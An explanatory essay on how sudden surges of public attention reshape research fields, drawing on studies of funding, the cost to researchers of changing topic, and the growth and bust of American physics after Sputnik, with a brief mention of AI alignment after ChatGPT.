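# Attention shocks and their lasting effects on the priorities of a research field

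## What an attention shock is and how it can change a field

An attention shock is a sudden, large rise in public or political attention to a subject, caused by something other than steady progress in the field that studies it. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 was such a shock for American physics, as were the anthrax letters of 2001 for research on dangerous pathogens. Some researchers are usually working on the subject already, but the shock makes more legislators, donors, journalists and students choosing a degree care about it. Money and newcomers tend to follow, and the larger field may end up studying a different mix of problems.

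AI alignment may be the latest field to go through an attention shock. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. It was a small specialty when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and AI became a subject of everyday conversation and politics. Earlier booms have had years or decades to play out, so they give some basis for judging which of alignment's changes came from the attention and which are likely to last.

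### Attention, discovery and need

A field can also grow suddenly because a discovery has opened new problems, and discoveries themselves attract publicity. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with a mathematical account of communication. By 1956 biologists, psychologists, linguists and economists were borrowing its ideas. In a short editorial, *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) attributed their interest partly to the fanfare around the subject and partly to the new lines of analysis the theory offered. He expected many of the borrowed concepts to prove useful, but he feared that the field's "somewhat artificial prosperity" would collapse once people noticed that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems.

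Good data can draw researchers to a subject, just as a new theory can. One professor interviewed for *Why and how has the United Kingdom become a high producer*, a study of British research on health inequalities, said the real reason for doing so much work on the subject was "just that the data was good", a motive that a chart of newspaper coverage would not show.

A rise in real need is harder still to separate from attention, because the events that create the need also make the news. When a new disease kills millions of people, research on it becomes more valuable whether or not anyone reads about the disease. *Shaping science* (2026), a study of addiction and pain research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found overdose and the development of treatments among the recurring themes. According to the paper, these themes probably reflected both public discussion of the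 overdose crisis and urgent unmet need, but it did not try to estimate how much each contributed.

One way to identify an attention shock is to check whether the underlying problem changed when attention did. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, observed that American concern about the environment had risen much faster than the environment had changed, which suggests a shift in attention. But this check requires data on the problem over time, which are often missing. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* had national figures on the burden of disease for only two points in time, two years apart. The burden changed too little between them to isolate the effect of need on research.

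### Money, people and problems

A shock can reach a field through its funding, through the people who join or leave, and through the problems that researchers choose. Funding usually changes first, then people, then problems, mainly because these channels run at different speeds. A legislature can vote money within one budget year, and a donor can give it in a week. A student attracted by the publicity needs about five years to finish a doctorate. Researchers already in the field could in principle switch problems at once, but switching is difficult, partly because expertise does not carry over easily, according to *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026). Grant panels slow them further. In *Governing Science*, a review of how funding and policy affect what scientists study, Gläser and Laudel (2016) report that panels favor proposals close to an applicant's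 past work, so researchers often start something new with money from a grant for something else. This suggests that much of a field's change of direction comes from people who join after the shock.

An attention shock may draw researchers into a topic even if funding has not increased first. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) compared topics associated with a prizewinner with other topics from the same discipline that had grown at the same pace, on six measures, for the ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 37% more new entrants than their matches. Nearly half of those entrants were at the very start of their publishing careers. Yet in the 2,853 topics for which NIH records allowed a check, funding was the same before and after the prize. This evidence is limited because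 a prize is a small shock, felt mostly within science, and the NIH is only one funder. Funding from other sources may have changed.

New money can also leave researchers' choice of problems largely unchanged. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 comparison by Leydesdorff and Gauthier of how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national priority programs. The Dutch researchers used the programs to expand the favored specialties, while the Canadians treated them as another source of income for work they were doing anyway. This was partly because the Dutch had general funding that kept their existing work going, so they could spend the new money on new work.

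### What outlasts the attention

The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones describe American policy as nearly constant for long periods, except when a crisis forces a quick response and governments start new programs or end old ones. Downs's essay is about the public attention behind such changes. He divided the course of that attention into five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle.

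In the first, pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and is often at its worst, but only some experts are alarmed, not the public. In the second stage, a dramatic event brings on "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which people notice the problem and believe that a determined effort will soon solve it. In the third, they gradually realize how much a solution would require, including sacrifices by large groups who benefit from the present arrangements. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. By then, another issue is usually entering its second stage. In the fifth, post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention, though interest occasionally returns.

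Downs was thinking of American social problems such as poverty and racism. He expected the cycle mainly where a minority suffers, where a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the causes, and where the problem is not exciting in itself. Research fields don't fit this description well. Hardly any voters have to give something up so that a laboratory can study nanotechnology, and disappointment is more likely to come from late results than from discovering that progress requires painful sacrifices.

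Downs's account of the last stage carries over better. He argued that the institutions and programs governments create while the public is focused on a problem almost always persist, and that a problem that has been through the cycle nearly always gets more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has yet to discover. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in 1964 to run its War on Poverty and which still existed when he wrote. The office was renamed in 1974 and lasted until 1981, when the government moved it into another department. Most of its programs continued there.

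Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 foundings, replacements and closures of US federal organizations from 1933 to 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In eleven of the twelve areas they could compare with Gallup polls, the peak came in the decade of greatest public concern or the one after. In five areas where the data allowed a comparison, organizational activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This average should be read with some caution, because the "before" period for defense and international affairs covers only 1933 to 1939, and a reorganized agency need not have a larger budget. Much of the later activity also consisted of replacing organizations founded in the first rush. Peters and Hogwood add that when a war or an energy crisis sets off the attention, the issue can't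 be expected to fade just because the public has lost interest. Similarly, if a research field keeps growing after public attention fades, this may only mean that the need was real.

An attention shock can leave lasting features in a research field. Laws and budget lines continue until someone acts to end them, and institutes have staff with good reason to defend them. The influence of trained people lasts longer. A student who enters the field at 25 because of a shock may still be supervising students 35 years later, on the problems they learned first. Editors of new journals need papers every year. Shared tools and measures may last longest of all, because they make one kind of work easier to do and compare, and so attract newcomers who have no memory of the shock.

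### Counting a field before and after

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 50 on theory and 50 on experiment. A shock brings 300 entrants, of whom 270 take up experiment and 30 take up theory. Theory now has 80 researchers, but its share of the field has fallen from 50% to 20%. This is an example of *dilution*, in which a problem's share of the field falls because work on other problems grows faster, even though work on the problem itself holds steady or rises.

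*Displacement* is an absolute fall in the work on a problem because people or money left it for the favored one. In the same field, it would happen if 20 of the theorists moved to experiment and all 300 entrants joined them. That would leave 30 people on theory, 7.5% of the total.

| | Theory | Experiment | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Dilution | 80 | 320 | 20% |
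| Displacement | 30 | 370 | 7.5% |
| Dilution, after half the entrants leave | 65 | 185 | 26% |

Showing dilution requires absolute numbers (of people, papers or inflation-adjusted money) as well as shares. Showing displacement also requires tracking individual researchers or grants to confirm that they moved to the favored problem. If a field has twenty fewer theorists, for example, they might have retired.

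Studies of whole scientific systems often measure only each discipline's share of papers. In *The geopolitics of knowledge*, Vorobeva, Lenormand and colleagues (2026) tracked these shares among the world's domestically produced papers over five decades. The mix changed slowly apart from three jumps, around 1987, 2002 and 2020, which they attribute to the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. This is good evidence that the balance of science can shift abruptly, but it doesn't show whether a discipline whose share dropped shrank or only grew more slowly than the rest.

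*Persistence* means that the new pattern of money, people or problems remains after public attention has fallen. If half of the entrants in the diluted field leave in proportion, 135 from experiment and 15 from theory, theory keeps 65 people and its share recovers only to 26%. The boom is over and the field has lost more than a third of its members, but the mix is still much closer to what it was during the boom than before it. As long as exits stay in proportion, theory returns to 50% only if every entrant leaves.

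Evidence of persistence therefore requires both a measure showing that attention has fallen, such as news coverage, and counts of the field from well after the fall. Rates of change can mislead because they show whether a field is still changing, not whether it has returned to its earlier state. Vorobeva and colleagues compare each year's mix of disciplines with the previous year's, and on one of their two measures the difference was back to normal soon after 2003. The mix had stopped shifting by then, but it could still have been entirely different from the mix before the shock.

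All of these counts are reliable only if researchers describe their work consistently, and a shock gives them reasons not to. *Relabeling* is describing existing work in the favored vocabulary without changing the work itself. If 40 of the 80 theorists in the diluted field start writing their abstracts in the language of experiment, a keyword search will find 40 theorists where there used to be 50, and an analyst will report a displacement that never happened. Gläser and Laudel call this window dressing. They also describe "umbrella terms", labels of unclear scope that help researchers win support and that suggest a joint effort where there may be none. They do not think it is all show, since money for a topic also increases real work on it. To distinguish relabeling from real change, an analyst has to compare the same researchers' questions and methods before and after the shock, which is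 slow but cannot be replaced by keyword counts.

### What would have happened anyway

*Distortion* is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove. It means a lasting allocation that is worse, by a stated standard, than the one the field would have reached without the shock. Anyone who alleges it needs both a standard of value and an estimate of how the field would have developed otherwise.

Without a counterfactual, researchers can credit a policy with a change that might have happened anyway. In 1989 Spain began to pay academics more if they published enough articles in international journals. The number of such articles rose, and a team of researchers credited the scheme. Gläser and Laudel recount that a later team found a similar rise among researchers whom the scheme did not cover.

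The same doubt applies to the jump that Vorobeva and colleagues found around 2002. Computer networks, signal processing and hardware were among the disciplines behind it, which the researchers interpret as a sign of security research after September 11. But many papers that appeared in 2002 must report work from before the attacks, and the internet and mobile telephones were expanding the same disciplines at the time. A change in the database's coverage could also produce a jump in more than forty countries at once. The most useful evidence for the researchers' interpretation is that China and Russia, which stood outside the American-led security effort, showed no such peak.

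Jin and colleagues' matched topics are a better model, although a prize committee might favor topics that are visibly about to take off, and they present their result as a correlation. A whole field that goes through a national shock has no set of closely matched fields to compare it with. Researchers have to use less closely matched comparisons, such as the field's own earlier trend, the same field in another country, or a neighboring field at home, which may have lost people to the booming field.

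The choice of baseline can change whether a shock appears to have helped or hurt a subfield. After the bust, the invented field has 65 theorists. If the number of theorists would have stayed at 50 without the shock, theory gained 15 people. If the field would instead have grown to 160 researchers, half of them theorists, theory is 15 people short, even though the number of theorists never fell below the original 50.

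Judging whether a shock has distorted a field's priorities also requires a standard. In medicine the obvious candidate is the burden of disease, but it has limits. *Why Most Clinical Research Is Not Useful* cites evidence that the amount of research on a disease correlates only weakly or modestly with its burden, so a mismatch after a shock doesn't prove that the shock caused it. The same essay warns against using burden alone, because work on a rare inherited form of high cholesterol uncovered a mechanism that may help many other patients. The standard also depends on whose burden is counted. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* reports that research priorities match national health needs better than global ones, so a national health ministry and an international one could disagree about whether the same portfolio is distorted. In the invented field, someone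 who thinks theory had run out of tractable problems will regard 26% as an improvement on 50%, and a head count can't prove them wrong.

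## What it costs researchers to change topic

When a subject suddenly becomes popular, many of the researchers who could contribute to it are busy with something else. Whether they switch depends partly on how much money and time switching would take and how much it would hurt the reception of their later work. These drawbacks are large for established researchers. They seem to be smaller, though still present, for researchers at the start of their careers.

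### The price of a new direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make a biomedical scientist change direction. Scientists who want an NIH grant usually propose their own project, but the agency also issues requests for applications, which reserve money for a narrow topic. Each of these competitions offered roughly $2–3 million for a subject such as childhood brain tumors or the treatment of opioid abuse, as Myers explained in a general-audience account, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*. Scientists differ in how far they would have to move from their current work to apply, so Myers could estimate the price of changing direction from who applied to which requests, and for how much money.

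Myers measured the distance between each request and each scientist's earlier publications by comparing their texts with the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For every term that two documents share, the algorithm multiplies its weights in the two documents, then adds up the products. A term weighs more if a document uses it often and less if it is common everywhere (the weight includes a factor of 1/√f, where f is the term's overall frequency). Two documents that both mention dengue are therefore rated much more alike than two that both mention cells.

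Myers then paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the requests, which made some 20 million pairs. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800. The model treats their choice as a firm's decision to enter a market:

chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money + d × expected rivals + other factors

Comparing b with c gives the price of changing direction. Suppose one step of similarity raises the chance of applying as much as four extra units of money do. A scientist would then want four extra units of money before accepting a request one step farther from their earlier work.

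Nobody records how many rivals scientists expect, so Myers estimated it. A large pot of money attracts more applicants, which makes it less attractive to each of them, so an analyst who ignored rivals would underestimate how much scientists care about money. Myers first used a version of the equation without rivals to predict each scientist's chance of applying. Myers then added up the predictions for everyone else to get the competition each scientist should expect, and put that number into a second version. In the robustness tests in the online appendix, this correction raised the estimated effect of money by about 70 to 90%.

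Even after the correction, funding has only a weak effect on which projects researchers choose. In the published estimate, making a project one standard deviation more similar to a researcher's previous work increases its appeal as much as quadrupling the expected grant funding. To show how small that difference in similarity is, the appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The average next project would be about as close to that work as a monkey trial of a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), a relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation closer would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. Most outsiders would struggle to say why the SIV trial is a bigger departure, but the virologist would need four times the expected funding to be as willing to take it up.

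Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding changes similarity by about 1%. Much of the response came from the few scientists who were already very close to a request. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

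Myers's estimated price includes everything that makes scientists reluctant to change topic, without separating the reasons. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000, specialized knowledge may be useless on another topic, and people like the work they have chosen. The distinction between these reasons matters for an attention shock because publicity may well make a topic more appealing, but it won't make equipment cheaper.

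Requests for applications are also a poor stand-in for a shock. NIH staff told Myers that they often use them to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and the requests don't appear to favor topics that were already popular. Politics does influence them, but only weakly. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader request for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens. So the fourfold figure mostly reflects what scientists require to work on subjects that nobody was especially excited about. They might switch for less if the subject were getting heavy news coverage.

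Targeted grants can be worthwhile despite high switching costs. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the request. In the published article, Myers concludes that the higher productivity of the scientists who pursue these grants may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. Targeted grants yielded at least as many publications as open grants, and the appendix shows no statistically clear difference in the standing of the journals.

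This result is encouraging for funders, but Myers limits it to the scale at which the NIH then used requests. A competition for a few million dollars can attract enough scientists whose work was already close to the topic. A national program a thousand times that size would have to recruit people whose work is much less related, and each additional recruit should cost more.

It is also unclear how long the winners keep working on their new topics. In the general account, which came out before the article, Myers wrote that the changes faded after four to five years, but the later slides describe them as persistent. The year-by-year estimates in the appendix stop at the fifth year after the award decision, so they can't show whether the changes lasted longer.

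### How the work of researchers who move is received

Some researchers change topic, with or without a grant to pay for it. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to these researchers' papers. It measures the size of each change, or pivot, as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the journals cited in the new paper and those cited in the researcher's earlier papers. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of those journals.

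For example, suppose a researcher's earlier papers contain 30 references to a virology journal and 40 to an immunology journal. The new paper has 15 references to the virology journal and 20 to an economics journal. Only the virology journal appears in both lists, which gives 30 × 15 = 450. This is divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, √(30² + 40²) = 50 and √(15² + 20²) = 25. The similarity is 450/1,250 = 0.36, so the pivot is 0.64. If the 20 references had gone to the immunology journal, the pivot would have been 0.

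Across 25.8 million papers, those with larger pivots tended to have less impact. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, meaning among the most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. Hill and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all fields and in patents, and it has grown stronger over the past five decades. They think narrower specialization is a likely reason. If so, an American physicist in 1957 may have found it easier to change topic than a biologist does today, although the data don't go back that far.

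The gap between 7.4% and 2.2% overstates what a given researcher should expect to lose by changing topic. People who make large pivots may differ from people who don't, for instance by already being less established. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, they found a much smaller penalty. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from differences between the researchers who pivot and those who don't.

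Even the comparison within one person's work has a weakness, since researchers may move just when their ideas are running out. Hill and colleagues used retractions to get around this. A retraction gives other researchers who had built on the paper a reason to leave the area that has little to do with their own talent or energy. These researchers made larger pivots than comparable colleagues, and their later papers had less impact. This is better evidence that moving itself reduces impact, but it isn't conclusive, because these researchers also lost results that their work relied on.

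COVID-19 allowed a test of what happens when an attention shock draws researchers into a subject, rather than a retraction driving them out. The median pivot was 0.82 for papers on COVID-19 and 0.60 for other papers, so the pandemic drew researchers unusually far from their earlier work. Papers on the disease appeared in more prominent journals than other papers with pivots of the same size. But the penalty for moving so far offset most of this advantage, and among COVID-19 papers too, those with the largest pivots did worse. The pandemic is an important exception to the idea that researchers hardly change topic. Many made a much larger change than the one Myers estimated would take a fourfold increase in funding, at a time when both the need and the attention were extreme.

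These findings don't prove that the pivots were a mistake. Citations count how often other researchers use a paper, and where it is published reflects what editors and referees thought of it. Neither measures the work's value to patients or the public. A modest paper on an urgent question that few people were studying could be more valuable than a celebrated one on a crowded question. A researcher's first paper in a new area may also be followed by a long series of better, useful ones.

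In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer wrote that an earlier draft had underexplored the benefits of pivoting, and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' editorial priorities might explain part of the penalty. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure distance. This measure can overstate how far researchers have moved if they start citing a different set of virology journals, and understate it if they change subject but keep citing general journals such as *Nature*.

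### Attention without money

Attention alone may draw researchers to a topic, even though money has such a weak pull. Jin and colleagues found that prizewinning topics grew without a rise in NIH funding. The growth began the year after the prize, which was probably too soon for the slow grant cycle to have caused it. To check whether funding explained the growth, they repeated the comparison using only matched topics that also had NIH money, and got the same result.

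Prizes also attracted scientists who had a lot to lose by changing topic. Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics had 47% more star scientists than matched topics, with stars defined as the most cited 5% of their discipline. Just under half of all entrants were beginners, so the rest must have come from other topics. This can fit with Myers's estimates because many of these moves were probably short, made by people already working on related topics. The study covers more than 11,000 topics, most of them narrow, and a scientist counts as an entrant after one paper.

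Newcomers did not displace the scientists already working on a topic. After ten years, prizewinning topics had 55% more continuing scientists than matched topics, although some of these must be newcomers from earlier years who stayed.

It is uncertain how much of the growth is due to attention. Topics grew more when the prize came with money, rewarded recent work or was specific to one discipline. Researchers may also take a prize for recent work as evidence that a topic is promising, so publicity may not be the only cause of the growth. Of the prizewinning topics, 40% did not outgrow their matched topics.

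### Changing direction before the doctorate

People who have not yet begun a research career have no laboratory to refit and little reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they can change direction with little disadvantage, using all 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large public research university from 2013 to 2023. Of the applicants, 38.5% sought a place in a different subject from their last degree.

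Xiang and colleagues found that an average-sized change of topic lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%, after controlling for grades, test scores, the program applied to and other factors. This is about the same effect as having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Applicants without a recommender who published in the target field did worst. Having one seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, though this result was statistically significant on only two of the study's three measures of how far applicants moved from their old topic.

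The disadvantage after admission looks larger but is less certain. At any given point in the program, students who had made an average-sized change of subject were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than students who had not changed, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. Students who changed subject had as many early publications as their classmates, were cited as often, and were as likely to produce an exceptional record. The comparison includes only students who were admitted and chose to enroll, so it may understate the disadvantage if admissions committees held applicants who changed subject to a higher standard.

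Nobody can convert these figures into grant money, the unit of Myers's estimates. Still, 0.8 percentage points is a small obstacle, and more than a third of applicants accepted it without any special incentive. Many students drawn in by a shock will not have to change discipline, as when a physics graduate chooses a fashionable branch of physics. The finding about recommenders, if it holds up, also suggests that growth makes further growth easier, because a field that has just hired many professors has more people who can supervise summer projects and then write recommendation letters.

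### Where the change in a field should come from

If it is hard for established researchers to change topic, a shock should change a field's mix of problems mainly through newcomers, either students choosing their first topic or researchers from neighboring subjects for whom the change is small. Most established researchers should keep working on roughly the same problems.

Relabeling existing work takes established researchers less effort than changing topic, since they can rewrite an abstract in an afternoon. When their papers suddenly fill up with the favored vocabulary, a better first guess is that they have relabeled their work or moved to a closely related topic than that they have changed direction, unless something as pressing as a pandemic is under way.

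The scientists in Myers's study could ignore a request and compete for an ordinary grant instead, and the estimates assume that the value of this alternative stayed fixed. This is reasonable when new money pays for a boom, and there is then little reason to expect displacement. But if a government takes the money from the budget for ordinary grants, incumbents who keep their topic may lose their funding. They would then accept a change of topic for much less than a fourfold increase, and some would leave research altogether.

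## American physics after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year, the US government passed a law that paid for thousands of graduate students in science and engineering. American physics grew quickly through the 1960s, then shrank more sharply than other fields in the 1970s. But the boom in physics had begun twelve years before Sputnik, so the satellite explains only part of it.

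### Growth before the satellite

The fullest account is *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, by the historian David Kaiser (2012). From 1890 to 1941, the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States doubled about every thirteen years. Between 1945 and 1951, it doubled every 1.7 years. Veterans were returning to university with government support, and the atomic bomb had given physicists great prestige. Research funding was also available. In 1949, the military and the agency that built nuclear weapons provided 96% of the funds for academic physics research, according to figures by the historian Paul Forman cited in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020).

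The number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States leveled off in the 1950s and began rising quickly again soon after Sputnik. Universities awarded about 500 in 1955, 1,000 in 1965 and more than 1,500 in 1970, according to Physics Today (2018). The percentage growth was much slower than in the late 1940s, but by 1970 universities were producing about a thousand more new physicists a year than in 1955. This growth also required new departments, and the number of universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970.

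### How a ratio became a law

Sputnik gave new force to an argument Americans were already having. In Physics Today, *Scientific Manpower* (1950) complained that the country had no effective way to stop the draft from wasting scientists' skills. Two Russian émigrés, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, later studied how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union was training. The CIA secretly funded both their research centers. The figures in DeWitt's first book, published in 1955, suggested that Soviet institutions produced two to three times as many graduates a year in engineering and applied science as American ones.

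The proportions Kaiser (2020) gives in a lecture show where this ratio came from. If part-time and correspondence students are included, the United States had four students in higher education for every three in the Soviet Union. About a quarter of the American students and three quarters of the Soviet students studied science or technology, which gives 4 × ¼ = 1 American for every 3 × ¾ = 2.25 Soviets in these fields. If only full-time students are included, the United States had three times as many students as the Soviet Union, and the same arithmetic gives equal numbers in science and technology, assuming that full-time students chose their subjects in the same proportions.

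DeWitt and Korol both warned against such comparisons, and Korol refused to print Soviet and American enrollments side by side. Many correspondence students never entered a laboratory, and a single instructor might have eighty of them. The categories were also misleading, because "engineering and applied science" included agriculture and health but left out mathematics and the natural sciences. Removing agriculture and health and adding the sciences cut the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. In physics alone, DeWitt's tables showed the United States graduating twice as many students as the Soviet Union.

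All of this was in print, but even before Sputnik, newspapers, the CIA, the Defense Department and members of Congress repeated only the ratio. After the launch, physicists joined in. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the government's Science Advisory Committee, met President Eisenhower on October 15, 1957, and urged him to use the satellite as a reason to train more scientists. According to Kaiser, notes of the meeting show that Rabi, or at least some of his colleagues, doubted that there was a gap to worry about. In December, Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, told colleagues that they had an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence the public. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, repeated the ratio on the radio. The margins of his typescripts contain penciled questions about where the number came from and how anyone had calculated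 it.

Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, the first major federal intervention in education in almost a century, in September 1958. The act provided about $1 billion for education in fields considered useful for defense. In its first four years it paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year, at a time when American universities were awarding about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. Kaiser therefore describes the act as an overnight increase of 70% in the country's capacity to fund graduate training in the physical sciences.

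The 70% figure probably overstates what physics gained. It compares students starting a fellowship with students finishing a doctorate, and some fellows drop out. Some of the money was also for the study of foreign regions and languages. The act was not the main source of support for physics students either. In August 1968, Physics Today reported that graduate education in physics still got most of its outside money through federal research grants and contracts. Other fellowships were growing as well. The National Science Foundation awarded 175 in physics and astronomy for 1955–56. For 1961–62 it awarded nearly 3,600 in all the sciences, and about 17% of them, or about 600, were for physics, according to Physics Today's *Fellowships* (1961), although the later total may cover more kinds of award.

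### Countries without a Sputnik scare

Britain provides a rough control. Its physicists had also worked on the atomic bomb, its universities trained doctoral students in a similar way, and physics had grown unusually fast there just after the war. But in the decade after Sputnik, British physics doctorates doubled at the same rate as doctorates in all subjects. In Canada, physics grew almost 20% more slowly than the average. In the United States, the number of working physicists grew faster between 1954 and 1970 than the number in any other scientific profession. The launch was news in all three countries, so news alone evidently doesn't explain the American growth. The United States also responded with alarm about national defense and a great deal of money, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

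The Soviet Union had no reason to be alarmed by its own satellite, yet its combined number of physicists and mathematicians grew at nearly the same pace as the American one from 1950 to 1974. Perhaps the arms race would have kept American physics growing without Sputnik, though more slowly. Sputnik's clearest effect was on the passage and timing of one law.

### The bust

Physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen 47% by 1980. Doctorates in all fields fell only 8% from their peak, although those in mathematics fell 42% and those in history 39%. The decline in physics had several causes. The Defense Department's auditors questioned whether basic research on campuses was worth the money, and students protesting the Vietnam War wanted the military off campus. The government ended draft deferments for graduate students in 1969. Relations with the Soviet Union improved, and a weak economy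 led to cuts in spending on both defense and education.

Jobs disappeared before students did. The American Institute of Physics ran a placement service for physicists looking for work, and Kaiser gives its figures:

| Year | Job seekers registered | Jobs on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 |

Twenty applicants for every job doesn't mean that 95% of new physicists were unemployed, because employers who can choose among many candidates have little reason to register with a placement service. In 1969, when the register already had several applicants for each job, 70% of job seekers with new physics doctorates had received at least one offer. The advertisements in the magazine also suggest that employers no longer had to look for candidates. Jobs accounted for 44% of its display advertisements in January 1958 and one out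 of 116 in January 1975.

The bust did not return physics to its earlier size. Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* reports, in rounded figures, that universities were still awarding about 1,000 physics doctorates a year at the end of the 1970s, compared with 500 in 1955. The world's physics literature also kept growing, though at about 3% a year instead of 12%. The effect on careers lasted longer. As permanent jobs became scarce, more graduates took temporary postdoctoral posts, and by 2004, 67% of new physics PhDs expected to start in one.

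### Cobwebs and bubbles

Economists often explain such swings with the cobweb model, named for the shape the market's path makes on a graph of salaries against numbers of graduates. Students choose a subject partly by its current salaries but don't reach the job market until about five years later. Suppose employers can take on 1,000 new physicists a year at the usual salary, and only 800 graduate. Salaries rise and attract too many students, say 1,100. When these graduate, salaries fall, so the next group numbers 950 and the one after that 1,025. Each shortage or surplus is half the size of the last, and the market settles down. If students react more strongly to salaries, the swings can grow instead.

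Kaiser thinks a speculative bubble is a better comparison. He points out that neither the cobweb model nor its refinements have ever accurately predicted the supply of and demand for American scientists, as an expert panel of the National Research Council acknowledged. The economist Robert Shiller defines a bubble as a situation in which prices stay high more because of investors' enthusiasm than because of a consistent estimate of real value. He describes three stages, which are hype, amplification and feedback. In physics, the hype was the careless use of DeWitt's ratio, the amplification was its repetition by physicists and officials after Sputnik, and the feedback came from a law that rewarded universities for recruiting more students. A bubble can form even if the shortage is imaginary, whereas the cobweb model assumes a real shortage to which students react too late.

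The comparison works well for the politics of 1957 and 1958, but less well for the job market. Until the mid-1960s the placement service had more employers than applicants, so a student who believed the talk of a shortage in 1958 usually found work. The crash came when the government cut spending, not when people noticed the ratio was wrong. Failed forecasts are also weak evidence against the cobweb model, since no model of students' choices can predict a war or a federal budget. The delay described by the model must have made the crash worse, because many of the people looking for jobs in 1971 had started their doctorates in the mid-1960s, when jobs were plentiful.

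American physics went through a similar cycle in the 1980s. President Reagan's military buildup and fear of Japanese competition raised enrollments almost to their 1960s peak, while the National Science Foundation projected a shortage of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. But the Cold War ended, and by 2002 annual physics doctorates had fallen 26% from their 1990s high. Biomedicine later went through a similar cycle. *Scientific booms and busts* (Harris, 2014), a review of a book by the demographer Michael Teitelbaum, recounts that Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003. By 2012 an applicant's chance of winning a major grant was significantly lower than before the doubling, because the number of applicants had grown even more than the budget.

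### Journals too heavy to carry

As the number of physicists grew, they published more papers, and keeping up with the whole subject became impossible. *Physics Abstracts*, which summarized the world's physics papers, printed 4,090 summaries in 1948 and more than 84,000 in 1971. The leading American journal, the *Physical Review*, grew from fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 to more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, advised readers to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away.

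When Goudsmit polled members of the American Physical Society in 1955, most of those who replied wanted to split the society's journal by subject. The council refused because influential members thought physics should remain one subject. In 1963 the journal began to appear in two sections, and when members were allowed to subscribe to just one two years later, only 45% kept both. The journal was split into four in 1970, the year submissions stopped growing. Submissions stayed flat for the rest of the decade, but the journals are still separate.

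Enrollments explain only part of this, and Sputnik even less. By the early 1950s, physicists were finding new particles almost monthly with new accelerators, and a field with more to study will specialize even if its membership is stable. *Physics Abstracts* also covered physics worldwide, not just in the United States. Still, Goudsmit plotted the journal's growth beside the society's membership in his annual reports, and a society committee advised using graduate enrollment to predict the size of future issues.

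### Quantum mechanics in a large class

Kaiser (2020) argues in *Quantum Legacies* that enrollments also changed what physicists learned. His example is quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and subatomic particles. The theory predicts only the probabilities of experimental results, and physicists have disagreed since the 1920s about what those probabilities describe and what happens during a measurement. Before the war, American teachers spent a good deal of time on these questions, which took up almost 20% of the lecture notes from J. Robert Oppenheimer's course at Berkeley. Caltech students kept notebooks of their oral exam questions, which show that examiners in the 1930s asked about the theory's physical meaning. In 1953, a student who had prepared for such questions complained that studying "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been no use, since the examiners wanted standard calculations.

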